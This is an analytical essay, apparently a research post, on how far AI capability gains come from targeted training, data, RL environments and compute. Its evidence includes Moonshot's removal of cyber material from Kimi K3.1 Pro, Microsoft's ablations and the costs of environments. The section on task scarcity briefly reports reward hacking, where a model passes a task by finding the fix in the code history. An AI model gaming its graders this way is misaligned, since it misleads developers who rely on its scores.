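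AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without a limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. In mid-2026, AISI found that allowing more compute per task changed the measured rate of progress, because recent models make better use of large budgets. The doubling time of 4.7 months therefore applies only to the budget at which it was measured.

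METR's figures have the same weakness. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With intervals that wide, only large differences between fields are informative. Harder tests can show whether an apparent difference is real, because a gap caused by saturation should shrink or vanish on them, while a gap caused by targeted training should remain.

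### Training tasks that resemble the tests

Training towards a test is also targeted training, but an observer who relies on the scores will overestimate the real progress it produced. METR (2026) points out that any task a program can grade could also become an RL task. To avoid overstating real ability, a test-maker would have to write tasks more realistic than the developers' own RL tasks, which is hard.

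Some tasks may already be in the training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks METR took from HCAST, one of its sources, carry some risk of this, and that models could have seen solutions to about a third.

Comparing scores across ways of grading can expose some of this. METR found that its agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Discoveries are a stronger test, since no model can have memorised a vulnerability that nobody had found or a proof that nobody had written. The 2026 results in both fields therefore rule out memorised answers as the main explanation. The models may still have practised thousands of similar problems, and the comparison is meant to detect the effect of that targeted training.

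The comparison most lacks a field that developers have certainly not trained on. *Claudiness* proposes a benchmark that tests something unusual and has not leaked into training data, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. One candidate is EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model improves with repeated attempts. Models struggled with it, according to the July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. One set of scores can't show a trend, but testing older and newer models on it would show whether general improvement reaches a field that nobody has prepared for. Researchers would need to do this soon, because a published game with automatic scoring is also a ready-made RL environment.

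## When developers change the training data or keep the base model

Outsiders rarely see two versions of a full-size model that differ in only one kind of training material. But developers sometimes change the material for their own reasons, such as limiting misuse, and publish scores for both versions. Economists call this a natural experiment, because it separates causes as an experiment would, though nobody arranged it as one. Releases that reuse an earlier model's pretraining also help, because a larger pretraining run can't explain their gains.

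### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without cyberattack material

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and published the weights in early November. A developer cannot recall open weights after they are downloaded, so Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability before the release. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that this ability had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general midtraining data and to security tasks among the RL tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

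Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting flaws in real software. The released model, K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version of K3.1 Pro that kept the cyber material scored 90.5%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* calls it "a similar version", so it may also have differed from the released model in other ways.

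Moonshot published scores on the same test for two rival Chinese models:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber material removed | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber material kept | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the scores. All five are multiples of 1/21, which would be unlikely if the test had, for example, 50 or 100 tasks. So the test probably has 21 tasks, and removing the cyber material probably reduced the number the model solved by two.

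The simplest way to express the effect is as a share of the whole gain over K3. The removed material accounts for 9.5 of 57.2 percentage points, or 17%. On the log-odds scale, the share is larger:

(log-odds of 90.5% − log-odds of 81.0%) / (log-odds of 90.5% − log-odds of 33.3%) = (2.25 − 1.45) / (2.25 + 0.69) = 27%

The two figures differ because log-odds give more weight to gains near the top of the scale. K3 solved 0.5 tasks for every one it failed, the released model solved 4.25, and the version with the cyber material solved 9.5. The ratio rose 8.5-fold in the first step and 2.2-fold in the second. The second step added only two solved tasks, but it cut failures from four to two.

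According to Maier, the test also gives a model three attempts at each task, which hides some of the lost reliability. If all the tasks were equally hard and Moonshot scored every model this way, the success rate per attempt would be about 54% with the cyber material, 42% without it and 13% for K3. The removed material would then account for 28% of the gain.

These percentages are imprecise because there were only 21 tasks. If removing the cyber material had no effect and the six failures of the two K3.1 Pro versions fell at random between them, the versions would still differ by two or more tasks about two-thirds of the time. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the effect of roughly −11 to +30 percentage points, so the cyber material could account for anything from none of the gain to about half. This range narrows somewhat because both versions attempted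 the same tasks. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be due to chance.

### Why neither percentage is the full contribution

Both calculations measure the effect of removing the material from a model that already had a great deal of general coding practice. Adding it to a weaker model could have a quite different effect. Suppose Moonshot had given K3 the cyber material without the other new training, and its score had risen from 33.3% to 60%. The material would add 26.7 points if it came first and 9.5 if it came last, and its Shapley share would be 32% of the gain. If K3 had lacked the coding skill to benefit and had gained only three points, the share would be 11%. None of Moonshot's three scores is for a model trained on the cyber material without the other new training.

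K3 is also a poor stand-in for a model with no cyber training. Moonshot filtered the midtraining and RL data for K3.1 Pro, but nothing in its account suggests it had done the same for K3. Some of K3's 33.3% may come from the kind of material Moonshot later removed, and the calculation does not count that contribution. The general pretraining text will also have included security discussions, which the filter for the later stages did not cover.

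Moonshot had no reason to remove everything either. Its stated aim was to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so the released model only had to stay behind the best closed ones. Three of those closed models scored between 83% and 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, against 74.7% for the released K3.1 Pro, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A filter built for that goal can leave in a lot of material that a researcher measuring the contribution of cyber training would remove.

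The other 83% (or 73%) of the gain should not be credited to scale, because K3.1 Pro had far more RL than K3, and much of it was on coding tasks, which are also targeted training. If debugging practice carries over to finding and exploiting flaws, the gain comes from training targeted at a neighbouring subject.

The amount that carried over is puzzling, though. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, a gain of about 0.22 in log-odds. Over the same period, the hacking score rose by 2.14, almost ten times as much, in a model trained without the cyber material. Tests differ in how sharply scores respond to ability, so the ratio shouldn't be taken literally. But for general coding skill alone to explain the rise, it would need to have an unusually large effect on the hacking test.

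One possible reason is that K3 was unusually weak at hacking for a model of its general ability. The US standards agency NIST, working with AISI, found it significantly behind the leading models at developing exploits. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The Decoder links such results to an accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. If that is true, and Fable usually declined to help with attacks, K3 would have copied its coding ability but not its hacking ability. A modest amount of later practice could then have greatly improved K3's hacking. Another possible reason is that the filter missed a lot of relevant material.

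### Releases that share a base model

If two releases start post-training from the same base model, they share the same pretraining and midtraining, so the difference between the releases comes from post-training. Outsiders often infer a shared base from a similar name or an equal number of weights, but a developer can train a new model of the same size.

There is no doubt about the base model for Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute published the weights from before and after the extended RL run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" with substantially more post-training compute. ITHome reports that the two models belong to the same family and that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, but also that Moonshot replaced some of K3's full attention layers (the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones) with a sparser design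 to reduce the compute needed for long inputs.

Removing cyber text from midtraining data can only affect a model that has yet to do that midtraining. K3.1 Pro must therefore have gone through some midtraining that K3 had not, either because Moonshot returned to an earlier version of K3 or because it added a stage. By the definitions used here, the two models share only pretraining, and "post-trained" includes midtraining as well as post-training.

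The comparison is still useful because pretraining on general text did not get bigger between the two models, yet K3.1 Pro did better on nearly everything Moonshot reported for both. On an internal factual accuracy test made up of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. The gains also appeared outside Moonshot, on the public ranking Agent Arena. It uses real sessions in which people asked AI agents to do long tasks to estimate how much better a model is than the average one. K3 was 0.9% above the average and K3.1 Pro was 5.1% above it, based on more than 17,500 sessions. In how reliably they ran commands, K3 was 4.5% below the average and K3.1 Pro was 7.9% above it.

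Moonshot ran RL jointly on "hundreds of downstream domains", so broad, steady gains like these are as consistent with extensive targeted training as with a bigger general training run. Comparisons between fields depend on finding some that developers haven't targeted, and a developer that targets hundreds at once leaves very few.

An earlier pair of Moonshot models shows another difficulty. t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking* says that K2 Thinking, from November 2025, is based on the K2 model that Moonshot had released in July. The published sizes agree with this, at about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining for the earlier model. The scores on two bug-fixing benchmarks were:

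| Benchmark | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Python) | 65.8% | 71.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.3% | 61.1% |

If the two do share a base, post-training accounts for the gains of 5.5 and 13.8 points, but not all of that gain reflects better training. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* reports that the newer model also uses more compute at inference, writing more reasoning and making up to 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. A fair comparison would give both models the same inference budget. Even then, some of the measured gain would come from training K2 Thinking to use long runs, because K2 might not use 300 steps effectively.

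Press reports disagree on the cost of training K2 and K2 Thinking. t3n attributes CNBC's figure of $4.6 million to K2 Thinking, while The Decoder attributes it to K2. If the figure covers only K2 Thinking's extra training, post-training was expensive compared with training the base model. If it covers all of K2, it doesn't show how much the upgrade cost.

Cursor's Composer 2 improves on its confirmed base model, Kimi K2.5, through both continued pretraining and RL. Separating their effects requires the version from between the two steps as well as the base.

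### How Microsoft decides whether a change helps

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* describes in unusual detail the ablations used to test changes to a model with about a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active for each token. Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, then midtrained it on another 3.55 trillion that emphasised science, mathematics and code. Midtraining used about 12% as many tokens as pretraining, compared with under 4% for Olmo 3, and nearly 18 times as many as Olmo 3's two midtraining runs combined.

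To test a new dataset or design, Microsoft's researchers train a "ladder" of models of increasing size, with a fixed number of tokens per active weight. They fit a curve to the baseline ladder:

L = f(C) = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the prediction error on held-out text, C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. The curve shows how much compute the baseline would need to match a candidate's error, which gives the candidate's compute multiplier, or what Microsoft calls the efficiency gain. The researchers look for changes whose gains persist up the ladder, because they have found that the apparent benefits of new datasets and design changes often shrink as compute grows. This finding supports Patel and Han's doubt that their 12-fold gain from data would carry over to frontier models.

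Whether a design change counts as algorithmic progress or a setback can also depend on whether researchers measure efficiency by operations or by training time. Only every other layer of the model uses a mixture of experts (here, 512 small networks). A version that used one in every layer had an efficiency gain of 1.03 measured by operations, but 0.82 measured by training time, because it used the hardware less efficiently.

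Design changes also help some subjects more than others. When Microsoft raised the number of experts from 256 to 1,024, the efficiency gain was 1.41 on general knowledge, 1.39 on code, 1.33 on mathematics and 1.13 on multilingual text. This is a problem for comparisons between fields, which assume parallel trends, because a developer that changed only the architecture would still have produced different rates of progress across fields.

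Microsoft also decides in advance which subjects matter. To turn nearly 40 held-out tests into one number, the researchers use

target = 0.5 × code + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

Code, mathematics, science and engineering receive 85% of the weight. When the researchers use the weighted score to choose a design or a pretraining corpus, they are aiming general pretraining at those subjects before midtraining begins. Scaling up the winning recipe would then favour the same fields, and an outsider would have difficulty telling whether scale or targeting caused the gains.

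Duplicate documents and leaked test answers can both distort the results of experiments like Moonshot's. When the same document appears in several of Microsoft's datasets, the pipeline keeps only the copy in the highest-ranked one. If a researcher removes that dataset, the copies in lower-ranked datasets come back, and the ablation understates what the documents contributed. A filter for cyber material also has to catch the copies in general code, or the model will still learn from them. Microsoft found that data meant to improve coding sometimes raised scores on obscure general-knowledge questions because test answers had leaked into the code repositories. Apparent transfer between subjects may occasionally be due to such leaks.

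Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 without any text written by language models and did not train it on the outputs of other companies' models. RL began from a model that had not been trained on examples of worked reasoning by an AI, and the resulting model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. In Olmo 3 and the midtrained Llama models, part of the gain at midtraining came from compute that DeepSeek and others had already used on their own models. MAI-Thinking-1 had no such help, so its RL gains must come from Microsoft's own tasks and compute. Measuring how much of those gains depends on the 3.55 trillion midtraining tokens would require a second run that applies the same RL to the model as it stood after pretraining.

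The RL stage also produced three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety, which Microsoft then combined into a single model. Each specialist's scores in the other two fields would be good evidence of how a large amount of RL in one field transfers to the others at full size.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes an ablation on when to introduce images into training. It compares three schedules with the same total number of tokens, a tenth of them from images. Images made up 10% of the data from the start, 20% from the halfway point, or 50% over the last fifth.

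| Images introduced | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 24.8 |
| From halfway, 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 24.0 |
| Last fifth, 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 24.0 |

The early, light mix of images did best, although the usual advice had been to add images late and in large amounts. It scored 4.8 points higher than the late mix on visual reasoning and 2.4 points higher on text knowledge. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with code in models of at most a billion weights, where a higher share of code could not make up for a later start. Only the timing changed here, not the compute or the amount of specialised data, so this gain comes from the training method. An outsider who saw only the two finished models would probably attribute it to better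 image data.

### What developers say caused a gain

Developers know what they changed, which makes their explanations valuable, but they rarely change one thing at a time. In its account of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot puts RL compute first and says that "each increment of RL compute delivers stable, predictable returns". It also lists improvements to the RL software, the machines that run the tasks, the scheduling of attempts and the checks on environment quality. Arctic-SWE showed that fixes to the training software and stricter graders can each add several points on a coding benchmark without more compute. The returns Moonshot describes therefore come from compute, tasks and tooling together.

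The launch of K3 had the same problem. Moonshot said that two new attention designs, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model. That single multiplier combines architecture and data, and it can't be split without the runs that Moonshot used to measure it. Maier similarly concludes that, without information on training data or compute, K3.1 Pro's gains can't be attributed to anything more specific than more and better RL.

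Moonshot has reasons to leave those details out. Kratsios also alleges that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls cover, so a precise compute figure could be evidence against it. Attributing the gains to RL compute also leaves no role for an American rival's outputs. Kratsios has interests too, since the argument that Chinese models advanced by copying is useful to the US government. Neither side's explanation should count for much on its own, and the records that would settle the question are the ones Moonshot has most reason to keep private.

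In its report, Microsoft credits its process for improving a model on a chosen domain, which it calls a "hill-climbing machine." It also says that careful work on data quality, not just quantity, was essential for the pretraining results and for later scores on reasoning tests. Microsoft has a commercial reason to stress that its data is clean and that nothing came from rivals' models, because it sells to businesses that worry about where training data comes from. It does not publish the full list of datasets or suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. The report's ablations are better evidence than its slogans because the baseline and the cost are given for each one.

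By Moonshot's account, nobody set out to teach the model to hack. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says that the cyber content had "naturally embedded" itself in the data. This is easy to believe of midtraining text, because a large collection of code will include security fixes and discussions of them. It is harder to believe of the RL tasks. Each one needs an environment and a grader, so somebody wrote or generated vulnerability-research tasks, even if only as part of a large batch of programming exercises. Training on such a task has the same effect whether or not anyone intended it, but the intent matters a good deal to outsiders who try to work out from a developer's stated plans which fields it has targeted, because Moonshot's plans would not have listed hacking.

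## What environment builders report and what developers spend

Many RL tasks come from outside companies that build and sell environments. These suppliers know what developers order, reject and pay for, which developers rarely disclose. For their January 2026 article, Barber and Denain heard from 18 people, nine on calls and nine by text or email. They worked at environment startups, leading laboratories and "neolabs", newer, smaller developers such as Cursor. Four others checked the findings without adding to them.

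Barber and Denain quote people without naming them and don't say how many held each view. Founders of environment companies profit when developers think they need more environments, so I trust the founders' complaints more than their forecasts of demand.

### What developers buy

The first reinforcement-learning tasks were in mathematics and code. Mathematics tasks are cheap to make because they usually need no environment, only a question with a checkable answer. But one interviewee thought mathematics "might be shrinking", and a founder said the tasks were easy to create but did not transfer as well to other abilities. This is consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which mathematics training transferred unevenly.

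Developers buy imitations of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal used by financial analysts for models to practice on. They evidently expect little of the skill needed for this software to come from practice on other tasks, such as algebra. But they may be paying partly for familiarity with the interfaces, which matters less for general reasoning.

Interviewees expected the most growth in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Coding tasks are still in heavy demand and have become more elaborate. Early ones required a fix that made failing tests pass, while newer ones may include the project tracker and code editor that a programmer would use. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups for their private code, because each new repository can be turned into tasks.

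In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a large data supplier, said that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Rane sees "some amount" of generalisation from RL but also fundamental limits, and says that laboratories now differ more in the fields they pursue. Scale AI is a poor sample of the industry because several laboratories mostly stopped buying from it after Meta absorbed much of the company.

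### Why good tasks are scarce

The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by finding the fix in the code's history. One founder said it took "many many iterations" to check a task for this problem.

The difficulty rules mentioned earlier also limit which tasks are usable, since the model must succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time and tasks are retired near 70%. A task the model always fails may be impossible, so one founder wanted a second person to solve such tasks without seeing the answer. Another interviewee would still include some of them, because they can become learnable as training continues.

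These rules also make tasks perishable, so a developer has to keep buying new ones. Founders said that managing experts and checking their work was hard, but that finding them was not especially hard. One neolab researcher worried about contractors who secretly use language models to write the tasks. One founder said that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

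### The price of a task

Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task and said $20,000 is possible but rare. The environment can cost extra. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. If each copy supports 200 tasks, that adds $100 per task for the website and $1,500 for the complex product.

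Developers also pay for the compute to train on each task, which Mechanize, a company that sells coding environments, estimates at about $2,400. The estimate assumes the task is used five times, with 64 attempts each time, at 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. A $200 task would then make up 8% of the combined cost of task and compute, and a $2,000 task 45%. Mechanize has an interest in a high compute figure, since it argues that cheap tasks waste expensive compute.

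Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), had guessed $10 to $1,000 of compute for a hard programming task, from 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. The choice between these estimates changes the result completely:

| Compute per task | Task's share at $200 | Task's share at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (Greenblatt, low) | 95% | 99.5% |
| $360 (Mechanize's attempts at cost) | 36% | 85% |
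| $1,000 (Greenblatt, high) | 17% | 67% |
| $2,400 (Mechanize) | 8% | 45% |
| $9,600 (Mechanize, task reused for four models) | 2% | 17% |

The $360 row uses a figure from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving its models for every dollar of revenue, so $2,400 of tokens at customer prices might cost it about $360 to generate. But Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has. If it could have sold those tokens, using them for training means giving up $2,400 in revenue, which is then the better estimate of their cost.

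### The budget of a whole company

Developers choose how to split their spending between tasks and compute, so the split is evidence of how they value a little more of each. If another dollar spent on tasks would improve a model more than another dollar spent on compute, a sensible developer would move money from compute to tasks until the last dollar spent on either brought the same improvement.

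In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026, about $19 billion. The environment spending would be about 5% of the compute spending, although the two figures come from different companies.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the 2026 figure went to training, research and internal use. At that rate, research compute costs about $12 billion a year, and a $1 billion environment budget would be about 8% of combined spending on research compute and environments.

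That share may already have fallen. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending is nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate over a full year, if two-thirds still went to research, $1 billion for environments would be less than 4% of research compute spending. Anthropic may also have raised the environment budget, and nobody outside the company knows whether it spent the original $1 billion.

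The accounts do limit how much Anthropic could have spent on data. R&D World reports that Anthropic's research and development expense for the first half of 2026 was $9.74 billion. Subtracting compute leaves at most $3.8 billion for data, salaries and everything else. Even if Anthropic had spent all of that on data, it would have spent more on compute. This assumes that the company counts data purchases as research and development.

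Data suppliers' revenues are also small compared with these compute bills, even though they include much more than environment sales. Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers, was bringing in close to $1 billion a year. In November, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* put American companies' data sales to Chinese laboratories at roughly half a billion dollars. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, 500 copies would cost $10 million, about 0.05% of its projected spending on research compute.

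### Why a share of spending is not a share of the gain

A 5% share of spending does not mean that environments produced 5% of the improvement. If OpenAI spent $1 billion on tasks and $19 billion on compute, and divided the money well, another $100 million would help equally whether it bought 10% more tasks or about 0.5% more compute. This applies only to the last dollars spent, and earlier ones may have helped much more.

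Suppose a developer buys four batches of tasks for $250 million each, which add 12, 6, 3 and 1 points to a score, while every $250 million of compute adds one point. It stops there because a fifth batch would add less than the same amount spent on compute. If it also spends $19 billion on compute, it gains 22 points from tasks and 76 from compute. Tasks then account for 5% of the spending and 22% of the gain. In practice, the gain from each also depends on the other, so dividing the total between them would again require a rule about the order in which to count them.

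Price can also be a poor measure of training value. Interviewees said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as an ordinary one, so most of the price pays for exclusivity. Useful data can be almost free. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, whose automated process turned 450,000 public code changes into 21,336 programming tasks. At the interviewees' prices, that many tasks would cost between $4 million and $43 million. Better web pages gave a 12-fold compute saving in Patel and Han's small experiment, but they would hardly appear in a data budget.

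The method also assumes that developers can buy as much of either input as they want. If good tasks are as scarce as the founders say, a developer may run out of good tasks to buy while another would still be worth far more than its price, and spending would then understate the value of environments. Compute is also scarce, which has the opposite effect. Anthropic bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the split in any one year partly reflects what managers expected a year or more earlier.

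Research compute is a broad category too. It includes failed runs and small experiments, some of which test new data, as well as final training runs. The figures make it unlikely that developers see environments as a substitute for compute, but they are much weaker evidence of how much of a particular gain either one caused.

### Would better environments cause a jump?

In 2025, some people expected AI progress to speed up sharply once developers had good environments. They thought companies had increased RL compute quickly but used poor tasks because they could not find enough decent ones, so the first large RL run with good tasks would bring a big jump.

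Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that better environments were "already priced into the existing trend". Developers had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and Greenblatt thought this had driven a substantial part of that period's progress. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, and each may feel like a breakthrough to the people working on it. On this view, developers need to keep improving their environments just to maintain the existing pace.

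This claim is about the speed of progress, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that environments caused half of the gains. Greenblatt expected better environments to be a big deal, though probably not the most important factor, and calculated that large companies could afford them. A developer that put 5% of its spending into environments could easily spend $1 billion on them, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each.

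Greenblatt argued that even if companies had only just begun to take environment quality seriously and the benefit was still to come, the money and staff would come from other work that was nearly as useful. To produce a jump in capability, environments would have to be a much better use of those resources than everything else developers were doing, and Greenblatt saw little public evidence that they were. Kourabi and Patel's account of OpenAI gives Greenblatt some support. They report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came without a new pretraining run. They credit post-training and RL compute "alone", but they also say that OpenAI fed data from earlier work back into midtraining.

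Another argument for a jump was that models would soon build environments for themselves. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, since models would help people build mediocre environments before they could build good ones alone. Greenblatt also doubted that fixing botched training runs would be worth more than a fourfold compute multiplier, or about half a year of progress.

Some readers were not convinced. One doubted that everything could already be accounted for when companies were short of people and of the ability to test ideas. Environment builders later told Barber and Denain something similar. Another reader noted that Anthropic had taken about a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots, so other companies might not do RL well until 2026 or 2027. A third expected computer use to improve suddenly once somebody assembled a large set of visual tasks with clear success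 criteria.

Readers also disagreed about GPT-5, then less than a month old. One found it far better than earlier models when using it in OpenAI's coding tool. Others, at least one of whom used a different tool, found it worse than Claude. The first reader took this as evidence that OpenAI had trained the model for its own tool. If so, a gain from environments could look like a large improvement to some users and a decline to others.

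### What the following year showed

Under Greenblatt's simple extrapolation, models would complete month-long software tasks half the time in about three years, or around September 2028. Progress since then has been faster. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. At the doubling time of 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027, a year earlier than Greenblatt's extrapolation. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 could move that date by several months either way.

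This doesn't show that good environments caused a jump. The 4.2-month doubling time describes progress since late 2024, so the faster pace had begun before Greenblatt wrote. Progress over the next year looks mostly consistent with that pace, at least until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. I think Greenblatt was right to doubt that environments would cause a jump, though the three-year extrapolation now looks too slow.

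Developers were also buying more compute as environments improved. You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. That is under a fifth of what Mohri and colleagues estimate for frontier pretraining, which suggests that much of the year's progress did not need record-sized runs. But "most" may leave out the strongest models, which set the trend.

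Models have also begun to replace some of the people who build environments. ChinaTalk notes that a developer who waits too long to buy a slide-making environment might as well have GPT-6 Astra make one. This roughly matches the gradual change Greenblatt expected, because it affects older environments that have already lost value. It also lowers what developers pay for tasks, so a falling environment budget could mean that tasks have become cheaper to make.
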